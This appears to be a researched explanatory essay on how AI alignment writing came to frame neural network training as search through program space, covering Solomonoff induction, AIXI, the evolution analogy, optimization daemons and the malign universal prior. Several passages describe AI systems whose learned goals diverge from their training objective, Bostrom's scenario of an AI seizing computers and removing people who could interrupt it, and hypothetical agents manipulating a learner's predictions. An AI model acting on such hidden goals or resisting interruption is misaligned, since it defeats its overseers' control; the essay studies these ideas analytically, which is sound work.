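# How AI alignment came to describe neural network training as a search through program space

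## What does it mean to say that training searches a space of programs?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers have in mind. Many writers in the field describe training a neural network as searching a vast space of possible programs until one is found that scores well at the training task. They usually worry about which program that will be, because many programs could score equally well but might behave quite differently outside the training data, and some might pursue goals that no developer wanted.

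The description draws on a mathematical theory of induction from the 1960s, comparisons with biological evolution, and machine learning's own vocabulary. It is partly a restatement of how training works and partly a disputable theory about what training is likely to produce. Telling these apart requires a rough idea of what happens during training.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, passes them through several layers of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear functions, and outputs other numbers. Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which gave alignment much of its present vocabulary,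 starts from the fact that developers specify an objective and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm sets the weights.

The objective is usually a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples. Gradient descent is the standard way to lower it. For each weight, the computer calculates how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. These rates make up the gradient. The computer then shifts every weight a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process from the new position. Each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where w is the weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, calculates the gradient on a random batch of the data at each step, which takes less computation than using all of it.

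If training is a search, it is an unusual one. At each step, the computer has one setting of the weights, measures the slope of the loss there, and changes the weights slightly, without ever comparing a list of candidates.

### Parameters, functions and programs

In a small example, the space being searched might be the set of functions from three inputs, each 0 or 1, to one output, also 0 or 1. There are 8 possible input rows, from 000 to 111. A function here is a full table of answers, one for each row, so there are 2^8 = 256 functions.

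Suppose the training data cover six of the eight rows, leaving out 011 and 100. The right answer is 0 for 000, 001 and 010, and 1 for 101, 110 and 111. A function that fits the data must give the right answers on these six rows but can give either answer on each of the other two, so 2 × 2 = 4 functions fit.

| Rule | Answer on 011 | Answer on 100 | Weights; bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first input | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0; 0 |
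| Take a majority vote of the three inputs | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 1; 0 |
| Answer 1 if the first input and at least one other are 1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 1, 1; −1 |
| Answer 1 if the first input is 1, or both others are | 1 | 1 | 2, 1, 1; +1 |

The last column shows one way to compute each rule with a single unit, which is about the smallest possible network. The unit treats a 0 among its inputs as −1, multiplies each input by its weight, sums the results along with a fourth adjustable number (the bias), and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise.

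We now have three spaces to distinguish. *Parameter space* is the set of all possible settings of the weights, including the bias, so for the single unit it has four dimensions. *Function space* is the set of all possible tables of answers, of which there are 256 here. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) named the link between the two the parameter-function map. It takes each setting of the weights to the function that the network computes with it. They write that SGD "searches in parameter space", and the map determines what effect its movements there have in function space. Whether a network does well on new inputs depends only on the function.

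The map sends many settings to the same function. For example, doubling all four numbers in any line of the table changes none of the answers. The map also may not reach every function. The single unit can compute only 104 of the 256, and whether the number of 1s among its inputs is odd is one of the functions it cannot compute. Adding a layer of intermediate units removes that limit. Valle Pérez and his coauthors worked with a network of seven such inputs and two layers of 40 units each. Seven inputs make 128 rows and so 2^128 functions, about 3 followed by 38 zeros, and they checked that their network could express almost all of them.

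*Program space* is the set of all algorithms. It is even larger because a program is a procedure, and many procedures give the same answers. One program for the first rule in the table reads the first input and returns it. A second looks up the answer in a stored list of eight. A third takes a majority vote, then reverses the result on 011 and 100. Adding steps that do nothing produces more programs, so infinitely many programs compute each of the four surviving functions.

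Alignment researchers care about programs because a goal, if a network has one, belongs to the procedure the network runs. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches for options that score high on an objective represented inside it, and they stress that this depends on the system's algorithm, not its input-output behaviour. But two programs that compute the same function give the same output for every input, so harm requires training to find a different function, one that matches the desired function on the training data but differs from it elsewhere. The inner procedure matters because it can help predict where the two functions will differ.

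The step from parameters to programs is also less exact than the step from parameters to functions, because weights vary continuously while programs are discrete, and there is no agreed rule for reading a program off a setting of the weights. It is reasonable to describe training as a search through either parameters or programs, but these are different spaces, and authors tend to switch between them without comment. Hubinger and colleagues write in their introduction that learning algorithms "search through a space of possible parameters", and about a page later they describe the same process as "searching for algorithms to solve some problem".

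### Solomonoff's ideal learner

Learning actually does range over all programs in a theory that Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, published in 1964. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) treats induction as the task of continuing a long sequence of symbols, on the grounds that almost any induction problem can take that form. It presents four models, one of which is equivalent to Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a probability for every hypothesis and revises these as data come in. In this model, the starting probabilities depend on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer able to run any program, print the sequence.

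*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) sets out the standard modern version, in which the machine takes its program from the flips of a fair coin. The chance of flipping a particular program of n bits is 2^(−n). The universal prior probability of some data is the chance that the machine's output begins with those data, which is the sum of 2^(−length) over all the programs that print them. To predict the next symbol, one discards every program whose output contradicts the data so far and combines the predictions of the rest, keeping their original relative weights.

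Each extra bit halves a program's weight. A particular 10-bit program has a weight of 1 in 1,024 and a particular 20-bit program has a weight of 1 in 1,048,576, so if both reproduce the data the shorter one counts 1,024 times as much. It would take 1,024 different 20-bit programs, all printing the right data, to balance it. (So weight can come from numbers as well as from brevity, and much of the later dispute over "counting arguments" turns on how the two are related.)

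The method is appealing because one can prove a limit on its total error. Suppose the data follow some computable rule, and the shortest program for it has K bits. The error at each step is the square of the gap between 1 and the probability the method assigned to the symbol that came next. Hutter shows in a few lines that these errors add up to at most ½ × ln 2 × K over the entire infinite sequence. For a 20-bit rule, the total is under 7. Because the total is finite, the predictor must become nearly certain of the right answer, even though it knows nothing in advance about the rule except that some program computes it.

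No computer, however fast, can carry out the method. To find the programs that print the data, one has to run them. Some keep running without printing anything useful, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no general procedure can tell which of these will eventually print the data. A very short program that should dominate the vote may therefore still be running. As one adds the weight of each program that succeeds, the total approaches the true value from below, but one cannot know how much is missing. Solomonoff did not think this made the idea useless. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, quote him in 1997 calling it "a kind of 'Gold standard' for inductive systems", and they compare it with perfect play in chess, which real chess programs can only approximate.

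Program length depends on the programming language, which is a more awkward problem for small cases. Switching from one universal machine to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator. That difference stops mattering when the sequence of data is long enough, but with eight rows of answers it can easily outweigh everything else. In most languages "copy the first input" is shorter than "take a majority vote", but someone could design a language in which it isn't.

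Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000) extended the theory from predicting to acting by introducing an agent called AIXI. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could be its environment and that agrees with its history so far, weights each by 2^(−length), and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter offers what he calls strong arguments that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent. In the details of his 2003 paper he is more cautious, and describes AIXI's universal optimality as a claim he expects to hold. The bound on squared gaps has a counterpart for AIXI, whose predictions also converge on the truth. For pure prediction, Hutter also bounds how much more Solomonoff's method loses through its mistakes than a predictor that knew the true probabilities from the start, but he points out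 that no similar bound can hold for an agent that acts. Like Solomonoff's method, AIXI is incomputable. Hutter's cut-down version, limited to programs of length l that take time t per step, needs computing time of the order of t × 2^l, which is infeasible for programs of any interesting size.

Early writers on alignment, much of whose work appeared on the online forum LessWrong, knew this theory well and used it as their picture of ideal learning. LessWrong Wiki's *AIXI*, a page that Eliezer Yudkowsky edited with others and that was last revised in October 2017, calls AIXI "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory". The comparison is with school physics, where nobody meets a perfect sphere but students need to be able to picture one before they can get far with harder cases. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations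 to work on alignment. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a technical report by Soares that MIRI announced in January 2015 (*New report*), reviews the problems of induction and action as Solomonoff and Hutter had formalized them, then examines what changes for an agent that is part of the world it is trying to learn about.

The main complaint about AIXI was that it treats the learner as separate from its environment. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* reports Yudkowsky's view that AIXI's reliance on Solomonoff induction makes it unsuitable as a model of real agents. He objects that the theory lets the learner and its environment affect each other only through sensory data and actions, while a real machine is inside its environment, which can affect it in other ways too. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*,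 set out to state such "commonly asserted failures" precisely and to prove that they occur.

Critics and admirers both started from an ideal reasoner that learns by weighing all possible programs against the data. This is good evidence that they habitually thought of learning in this way, which also led to some strange questions, such as whether the universal prior might contain hostile agents. It is weak evidence about neural networks, because these texts are about an ideal reasoner. Gradient descent does not enumerate programs or keep a weighted set of them, and its formula has no term for program length. It might still favour short programs, but that would have to be shown.

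### The expressiveness, selection and sampling claims

Someone who describes training as a search through program space may be asserting any of three things.

The *expressiveness claim* is that a network's weights can encode a very wide range of algorithms. It concerns what the network could compute under some setting of the weights, not how likely training is to find that setting. We can establish it by construction, as in the last column of the table for four rules, or by a check like that of Valle Pérez and colleagues. But a network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of work on each input, so a single pass cannot run every program a Turing machine can.

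The *selection claim* is that training selects algorithms by their scored outputs and not by the goals inside them. In the example, copying and voting get exactly the same loss on the six training rows if their outputs are equally confident, because the loss doesn't depend on how the outputs are produced. The claim needs two qualifications. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which depends directly on the size of the weights, though not on anything one would call a goal. More importantly, the gradient depends on how the outputs would change if the weights changed, and this differs between two settings of the weights that currently give the same answers. The next training step therefore depends on the mechanism even when the loss does not.

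The much stronger *sampling claim* is that the trained network is like a random draw from a weighted space of programs, restricted to those that score well. Valle Pérez and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption about parameter settings instead of programs: "Stochastic gradient descent samples the zero-error region close to uniformly." The zero-error region is the part of parameter space where the network gets every training example right. They call the assumption informal and add that even where it is inexact, functions that take up more of parameter space should probably still turn up more often.

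A sampling claim is indefinite until its author says how the functions are weighted. If every function counts equally, each of the four survivors in the example has a 1 in 4 chance. If the single unit's three weights and its bias are instead drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, one draw in 16 gets all six training rows right. Of those draws, two thirds copy the first input, one sixth take a majority vote, and the other two rules get one twelfth each. These odds are exact and match the rules' relative shares of the four-dimensional parameter space. Weighting by program length would give a third set of odds, which would depend on the programming language.

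Gradient descent gives yet another. All four numbers start at zero, and the loss is the common one for yes-or-no answers. It adds ln(1 + e^(−m)) for each row, where m is the unit's total if the right answer is 1 and minus that total if the right answer is 0. Over the six rows the loss starts at 4.16. The first input matches the right answer on all six rows, while the second and third each match it on only four, so the first step raises the first weight three times as much as each of the others. With a step size of 0.1, that step on the full data brings the weights to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, leaves the bias at 0, and lowers the loss to 3.17. The unit now gets all six rows right. On the missing row 100 its total is 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1, so it answers 1, and on 011 the total is −0.1, so it answers 0, which means it copies the first input on both missing rows too. Every later step widens the gap between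 the first weight and the sum of the other two, and the bias stays at zero, so these answers never change.

For this unit, the expressiveness claim holds for all four rules because some setting of the weights computes each of them. The selection claim also holds, because the loss depends only on the scored outputs. The sampling claim fails under every weighting mentioned so far. A random draw from the settings that fit would produce the majority vote one time in six, but this procedure never produces it. Starting from random weights would make the early part of each run vary, but the method doesn't guarantee that the variation would match those odds. The method's inductive bias determines which rule it finds among those that fit the data equally well. Here, that bias comes from the path gradient descent takes from its starting point of zero.

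An example with four adjustable numbers can't tell us much about large networks, and it takes experiments to find out how closely real training resembles a random draw. But the example does show what an argument has to supply. To warn that a network might have learned to vote when its developers wanted it to copy, someone needs only the expressiveness and selection claims, which are that voting was available and that no training score counted against it. Anyone who says the network probably learned to vote, or who puts a number on the chance, needs to name a weighting and give a reason to think that training follows it. Alignment authors have made both kinds of argument, often in the same words, so readers have to work out which claim each author is relying on.

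## How did evolution become the standard example of a search that produces minds?

Nobody can run Solomonoff's ideal learner, which weighs every possible program. Natural selection is a real process that has already produced minds, so alignment writers had an obvious reason to study it. *Evolution*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, gives this reason, calling human evolution the only example we have of fully general human-level intelligence.

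The usual argument starts with natural selection, which favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. It produced human beings, who care about food, sex, friends and children for their own sake, and many of whom use birth control. So a process that scores minds on one thing can produce a mind that wants something else, and gradient descent might do the same. The early versions of this argument did not mention artificial neural networks, and they gave different explanations for why humans came to want things other than reproduction. Some of those explanations apply to neural networks much better than others.

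### Wei Dai's message of 2003

On 31 December 2003, Wei Dai, a programmer known for an early proposal for digital money, posted a message titled '"friendly" humans?' to SL4, a mailing list about advanced technology. Yudkowsky had coined the term "Friendly AI" two years earlier. Dai asked why people are not "faithful servants of our genes", and whether anyone trying to build a friendly intelligence greater than our own could learn from the answer.

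In Dai's account, people had kept reproducing because of built-in desires and beliefs learned in childhood, such as the belief that God wants them to be fertile. Birth control made the desires easy to satisfy without having children, and from the printing press onwards, new ways of communicating let rival ideas spread faster than the beliefs could adapt. Dai expected a superintelligence to get around its built-in desires just as easily, and to find the reasons we give it for being friendly to humans as silly as many people now find "fill the earth". He saw some hope in keeping such a system away from persuasive ideas, for example by building only one, or by stopping several from discussing philosophy.

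The message doesn't describe a search or a space of programs. The trouble it describes comes mostly after the mind exists, when new ideas and inventions change what that mind does. It seems to have had little influence. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* lists it as an early statement of a similar idea, but when Dai reposted it in *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*, he wrote that it had gone mostly unnoticed. He had largely forgotten it too, and he thinks MIRI probably reinvented the idea around 2016.

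### Yudkowsky's essays of 2007 and 2008

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (November 2007) attributes the same mismatch to how evolution builds things. He first argues that a creature that cared only about reproduction is possible in principle. It would eat without needing a separate drive to do so, because it would know that starving prevents reproduction.

Evolution did not produce a creature with the explicit aim of reproducing because it works by small changes to what already exists. Long before any animal could reason about distant consequences, natural selection had favoured brains that rewarded immediate things that usually led to more descendants, such as sweet or fatty food, sex and nest-building. Selection on a single criterion had therefore produced many different desires. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of these rewards. That took a much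 smaller change than replacing the whole system with an explicit aim of reproduction, a concept that no human had before the twentieth century.

In the conditions where humans evolved, wanting sweet food and wanting descendants led to much the same behaviour, just as copying the first input and taking a majority vote agree on the six training rows of the eight-row example. Sweets and condoms correspond to the two rows missing from training. Yudkowsky explains the outcome by where evolution started and which changes were within its reach. He never argues that evolution produced a taste for sugar because most of the possible minds that reproduce well have one. His explanation is therefore closer to the explanation of why gradient descent found the copying rule than to a random draw among the rules that fit.

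The essay discusses reward learning in animals and does not cover artificial networks. Yudkowsky is glad that humans turned out as they did, so the essay isn't a warning either. But later writers on AI used it. Its LessWrong page lists more than a hundred posts and comments that link to it, including discussions of AI goals from 2023 and 2025 and a June 2024 post titled *The Standard Analogy*.

The language of search comes from *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, which Yudkowsky published in June 2008 as *Optimization and the Singularity*. He describes intelligence and natural selection as two kinds of optimization process, meaning a process that hits very small targets in a large search space. For example, jumbling a car's parts at random will almost certainly not produce anything that can travel, but an optimization process can make a working design probable.

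This bears on the sampling claim because Yudkowsky argues that the results of optimization do not resemble a random draw from the full space of designs. They might still resemble a random draw from the small set of designs that work, but the essay does not address that. It is about how quickly an AI that rewrites itself might improve, not what it would want. Yudkowsky also calls the comparison with Earth's history "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions.

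In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, also from June 2008, Yudkowsky asks the reader to picture a map on which all human minds fit in a tiny dot inside a much larger region of possible minds. That region lies within a still larger space of optimization processes, which includes natural selection and, arguably, Hutter's AIXI. He then introduces numbers by considering only the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim that all of these minds have some property has "two to the trillionth power chances to be falsified", and a claim that at least one of them has it gets as many chances to be true.

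Two to the trillionth power is a number with about 300 billion digits, but it only counts the bit strings that exist. Many of them would describe the same mind with different padding, or no mind at all, and the essay doesn't explain how an actual AI would come to be one of them rather than another. The count supports a warning against assuming that every AI must behave in some familiar way. It is close to the previous section's expressiveness claim, although it concerns all possible minds rather than those a particular network could encode.

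### Bostrom on search, and Thompson's circuit

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the dangers of search while considering a proposal to build advanced AI as a passive tool. A programmer who writes ordinary software has to work out the solution first. Bostrom argues that with more advanced AI, the programmer could hand over more of that work. In the extreme case, the programmer would only write a formal test of success, and the machine would search until it found a solution that passed.

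He expects such searches to cause trouble in two ways once they become powerful enough. The machine might find a solution that passes the test in a way nobody intended. If the first passing solution it finds is to turn the planet into paperclips, that is the solution we get. Or the machine might plan the search itself, and its plan might begin with acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who could interrupt it.

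Bostrom's evidence for the first danger is that even simple evolutionary searches produce strange solutions. In one experiment, a search had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal, without the capacitor that engineers would consider essential. It instead produced a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. In another, researchers bred flour beetles for small populations by selecting among groups. The beetles had fewer young and developed more slowly, but they also ate each other more.

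His best-known example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex. Thompson (1997) describes it as the first circuit evolved directly on a field programmable gate array, a chip with rewritable internal logic. The task was to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one (Elektor Magazine, *Circuit Shorts*, 2021). Thompson scored each candidate by running it on the real chip, then produced the next generation from the better ones. After thousands of generations, the search found a circuit that worked without a clock, which engineers would normally use for this task. The final circuit occupied a 10 × 10 array of cells. Some cells had no connecting path to the part that produced the output, yet the circuit performed worse when they were held at a constant value. According to Bostrom, these cells contributed through side effects such as electromagnetic coupling, which a human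 designer would normally treat as a nuisance.

Thompson had wanted to let evolution use the physical behaviour of the silicon freely, instead of treating the chip as a fast way to run an idealized design. The experiment is good evidence that a search which scores only performance can find mechanisms that no engineer would have considered. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the circuit did the job Thompson scored it on. The beetles come closer to what worries people, since they met the criterion in an unwelcome way. But the beetle populations did get smaller, whereas humans often act against the criterion that shaped them.

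In Bostrom's passage, an AI searches and finds a plan or a design, whereas in later alignment writing, the training process searches and finds the AI. Bostrom did discuss neural networks. *Re: Genius dogs*, a 1997 message on the Extropians mailing list, quotes him suggesting that a very simple genetic algorithm or neural network learning rule might reach superintelligence with enough hardware. *Superintelligence* notes that some networks are opaque and that this might be a reason to avoid them. But his argument about search is not about gradient descent, and readers made that connection themselves. In the comments on *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, a post for a LessWrong reading group on the book, one participant suspects that only opaque searches, such as those using neural nets, could generate agents internally. Another comment cites the 2019 paper on learned optimization for the idea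 that a search can find an agent whose goals differ from the search's objective.

Critics soon asked how any search would find such a thing. Haggstrom (2015) describes a debate with the computer scientist Thore Husfeldt about a "Library of Turing", an imaginary library of all possible programs. Husfeldt accepted that some program in it is far more intelligent than any human, but he questioned the step from there to somebody finding it, which he thought would look trivial only to people outside computer science. The number of possible programs supports his doubt if the search is blind. There are about 2 × 10^90 programs of exactly 300 bits, which is less than a line of text, and that is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The natural reply is that evolution found human minds after trying only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes. But that reply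 works only because evolution follows a path from one viable organism to the next, so anyone who gives it has to accept that the path affects what gets found.

### The analogy, part by part

These texts contain most of the pieces of the modern analogy, though no single one of them sets it all out for neural networks.

| Part | Natural selection | Training a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What changes during the search | The genomes in a population | One setting of the weights |
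| What does the scoring | Differences in how many copies of their genes organisms leave | A loss that developers choose |
| Where the next candidate comes from | Random mutation and recombination | A small step down the slope of the loss |
| What the search produces | A body with a brain, which goes on to learn for a lifetime | A network that computes a function |
| What the product pursues | Food, sex, status, children and much else | Whatever goals its algorithm contains, if any |

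The comparison supports the selection claim well. Natural selection acts on a brain only through what the animal does and how many descendants result, so a wish for descendants has no advantage over a taste for sugar if both lead to the same behaviour. Similarly, the loss depends on a network only through its outputs. The two processes differ most as searches in the third row, because a gradient depends on how the network produces its outputs, while a mutation does not depend on the brain at all.

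*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution isn't a person and has no goals for humans to betray. The post then offers a repaired version, in which evolution is treated as a loss function, humans don't want to minimize that loss, and therefore AIs won't want to minimize theirs. This answers the objection about goals, since a score needs no purpose behind it and the table works equally well without one. The inference from humans to AIs is a bigger problem. One case in which a search produced minds that don't care about the score proves that this can happen, but not how often, and a single case from a very different process is a poor basis for guessing.

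### Who designs the learning algorithm?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2021) argues that the table pairs up the wrong things. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the range of human abilities. Byrnes says the analogy with evolution holds only if AGI development meets three conditions. First, an automated outer process has to search for an inner algorithm. Second, the outer process has to do most of the design, so that people see the result without understanding how it operates. Third, the inner algorithm has to be able to think intelligently without the outer process running, just as a person can answer a question without waiting for further evolution.

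Byrnes doubts that all three will be true. Evolution produced the learning algorithm that brains run, whereas people write the learning algorithms used in AI. He therefore prefers a comparison in which engineers take the place of evolution. The human genome then corresponds to the code they write, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained network.

He gives two reasons to expect this to continue. First, people who wanted flying machines studied wings and aerodynamics rather than breeding aircraft through thousands of generations. Second, automated search is good at producing algorithms that are hugely complicated and need little computation to run, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few simple principles, and testing a single candidate can take weeks of computation.

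Some readers replied that researchers had already used evolutionary search to find learning algorithms, in projects such as AutoML-Zero. Byrnes had allowed for exceptions but said he knew of none that had produced the best available results. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is a harder case for him. He concedes that an automated search produced a network that learns in a sense, because its earlier layers pick up information that later layers use. He sets it aside because he doubts that this type of learning is enough for AGI.

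Much of his argument now depends on that doubt. Large language models fit his three conditions fairly well: gradient descent sets the weights, people struggle to explain the result, and the weights normally stay fixed while the model answers a question. If systems like these prove sufficient for AGI, his historical argument becomes much weaker, though his preferred comparison, between training and lifetime learning, could still be the better one. He still expects very difficult problems in either case with inner alignment, which means getting a trained system's own aims to match what training scored.

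### Could evolution shape what a brain learns?

Quintin Pope took a related objection further in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (April 2023), which won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas and the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who predict it often point out that humans went from stone tools to spacecraft very quickly compared with the pace of evolution.

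Pope attributes that speed to human culture, which let people pass on what they learned. Evolution could pass on only changes to genomes, so what animals learned during their lives was lost when they died. He supposes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, culture still moves about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. Pope argues that AI training has no similar store of lost learning to recover, because developers put most of their computation into one long training run and keep the result.

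Pope's second argument is about goals and matters more here. He objects to the usual analogy, which treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment, meaning use after training has finished. A modern person's brain has been learning from modern rewards since birth, so ancient and modern humans are, in Pope's words, "different 'training runs'". Comparing them therefore shows what happens when the same learning system starts afresh on different data, rather than what a finished system does when its surroundings change.

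Pope concludes that we should not cite evolution when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration. He compares evolution to a fictional car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars explode because the insane clowns in charge used landmines as hubcaps. The only lesson for other manufacturers is not to do the same.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, thinks this goes much too far. He argues that explaining one development in human history doesn't make the rest of evolution irrelevant, and that the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. He also changes the example. If EVO-Inc. had come to dominate the market and had built the world's most functional cars, its methods would be harder to dismiss. Pope replies that the clowns were meant to show that two situations can look alike but have entirely different causes, and that the outcome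 of one should then not change our expectations about the other. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes the history instead, and calls part of Pope's account of evolution misleading. The claim that all animal learning dies with the animal is too simple, since many young songbirds learn their songs from adults. How much this weakens Pope's estimate is less clear, because human culture accumulates far more than birdsong does.

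I think the dispute over goals depends on which part of a human corresponds to a network's weights, and that Pope's objection is strong but incomplete. If the weights correspond to what a person has learned, then he is right that evolution never trained them, and childhood is the better place to look for evidence. If they correspond to the genome, the old argument still holds. Modern people inherit much the same taste for sugar that their ancestors had, so something natural selection shaped has moved into a new environment, where its results no longer track reproduction. A network's weights resemble a genome in that the outer search adjusts them directly, and an adult brain in that they store detailed knowledge.

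### What follows if AI has no evolutionary past?

Some researchers are reassured by the difference between evolution and engineering. In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich describe an argument that they trace to Zador and LeCun (2019). It holds that humans crave dominance because natural selection made them that way, not because they are intelligent, and that there is no reason to expect the same craving in AI systems, since they will not be products of natural selection.

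Boudry and Friederich note that others consider this false reassurance. One reply, which they leave outside the scope of their paper, is instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal. A system might then seek power as a means to its goal, even if it had not inherited a desire for power.

The argument from Zador and LeCun is a good answer to the claim that AI will be ruthless because evolution is ruthless. It barely affects Yudkowsky's argument in *Thou Art Godshatter*, which requires a process that scores behaviour and a product that could behave well for reasons other than the score, but doesn't require AI systems to compete or reproduce. Neural network training scores behaviour by construction. The example of human evolution can make it plausible that training also yields such a product, a network with goals of its own, but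 it can't settle whether this happens.

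## What were optimization daemons, and why did they need a rich space of programs?

Yudkowsky then turned the example of human evolution into a general claim about optimization in *Optimization daemons*, an article on Arbital, a website for explanations of technical ideas. The article appeared "probably in 2016", according to LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization*. "Mesa-optimization" is the newer name for much the same idea.

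Yudkowsky claims that a system under enough optimization pressure can become an optimizer itself. He calls the new optimizer a daemon, especially if it is more powerful than the process that produced it or has a different goal. By this definition, humans are daemons of natural selection. He also imagines an AGI that heavily optimizes one of its internal systems until a daemon suddenly takes over. The daemon's goal is to maximize something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. In this example a working AGI runs the search, whereas later writers applied the idea mainly to the training that produces an AI.

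### Four ways to rule out daemons

Yudkowsky wants at least one of four conditions to hold wherever any optimization takes place:

1. The optimization pressure is too weak to create daemons, and people reliably know this. He thought the pressure seemed weak enough in all the systems of the time, but he did not claim that anyone knew it.
2. The thing under optimization is not "Turing-complete or otherwise programmatically general", and the restricted space of solutions cannot contain a daemon, however hard the search.
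3. The AI understands optimization and daemons well enough to avoid building anything outside itself that reasons.
4. Any reasoning subagents that the AI builds share all its goals and safety properties, down to obeying the same shutdown button.

Conditions 3 and 4 describe an AI that understands what it is building. Gradient descent is a formula with no such understanding, so a developer who wants to rule out daemons in ordinary training has to rely on weak optimization pressure or a restricted space of programs.

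Yudkowsky's example of a restricted space is a neural network with three layers, fewer than a trillion neurons and no recurrence, meaning that information passes from input to output once, without loops. He thinks such networks will probably not produce daemons "no matter how hard you optimize them". A network of that size could have an enormous number of weights, and even a shallow network can approximate a great variety of functions if it is wide enough. But three layers allow only about three steps in sequence, however many neurons each layer has. Planning requires considering an action, working out what would follow and comparing that with the alternatives, which is hard to fit into three steps.

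A space of programs is "rich" if it contains the right kinds of algorithms. The danger of optimization daemons grows with this richness, and counting weights or functions is a poor way to measure it.

This condition relies on the expressiveness claim. A space without daemons is safe to search, but even if a rich space contains them, a particular search may never reach them. Yudkowsky writes only that optimization *can* create daemons and gives no probability. He comes closest when discussing their goals, where he denies that humans turning out more humane than natural selection gives an AI's daemons a significant chance of being humane too. His reason is the orthogonality thesis, the idea that high intelligence can go with almost any goal.

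Large language models do not clearly meet the condition. Each pass through a model uses a fixed number of layers, but each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a computation can continue over thousands of passes. Developers could forbid this, but their models would probably lose many of the abilities they want.

### Hostile agents in the universal prior

Solomonoff's ideal learner considers every program, so its space is the richest possible. In *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents inside some of those programs could manipulate the learner's predictions. Mark Xu developed the argument with examples in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), crediting Christiano's post for it.

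Suppose somebody points a camera at the world, feeds the resulting bits into Solomonoff's method and uses its predictions to make important economic decisions. We would like the method to rely on a program that contains the laws of physics and instructions for finding this camera and reading its bits. The laws might be quite short, but the instructions might be long because they have to pick out one camera from everything else in a large universe.

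Other short programs simulate different universes. Some of these universes have simple rules but run long enough to produce life, and eventually civilizations. Such a program also needs a rule for turning its universe into a string of bits, such as reading one particular cell at regular intervals.

The inhabitants might discover that their universe has a very short description. They could then work out that it carries a lot of weight in the universal prior, and that people elsewhere might be using that prior to make decisions. If they cared about what happens there, they could take control of the cell and write in it whatever they expect the camera to record, so that their program would keep predicting correctly and keep its weight. When an important decision came up, they would write something else. They would not need to contact anybody, because the learner runs their program along with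 all the others.

Whether this works depends on how many bits each program needs. In an invented example, the laws of physics take 300 bits and finding the camera takes 200, so the intended program needs 500. The inhabitants' universe takes 250 bits and the rule for reading it takes 50. The inhabitants want to influence 2^100 different sets of predictions and divide the readable places among them, so picking out a place devoted to our camera takes another 100 bits. Their program therefore needs 400 bits and outweighs the intended one by a factor of 2^100. If they had to divide the places among 2^250 sets of predictions instead, their program would need 550 bits, and the intended one would outweigh it by a factor of 2^50.

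The inhabitants have an advantage in this contest because they can work out for themselves which predictions matter. A program that looked for important predictions mechanically would need a definition of "important", which would take extra bits to specify.

The argument is compatible with Hutter's bound on the method's total error, which is about 173 for an intended program of 500 bits. Each manipulator can also make only one false prediction, because that eliminates its program. But 173 confident mistakes could do great harm if somebody hostile chose when they happened.

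Sceptics doubt that the manipulators' program would have an advantage over the intended one. The intended program has to specify a camera, but the manipulators' program must specify a readable place, and its inhabitants must divide their efforts among everyone they hope to influence. No one has calculated the size of these effects, which depend on the programming language. Xu suggests that the inhabitants would look for users whose version of the prior gives their universe a very short description. That would help them with some users, but the danger to any particular user would then depend on an arbitrary choice of language.

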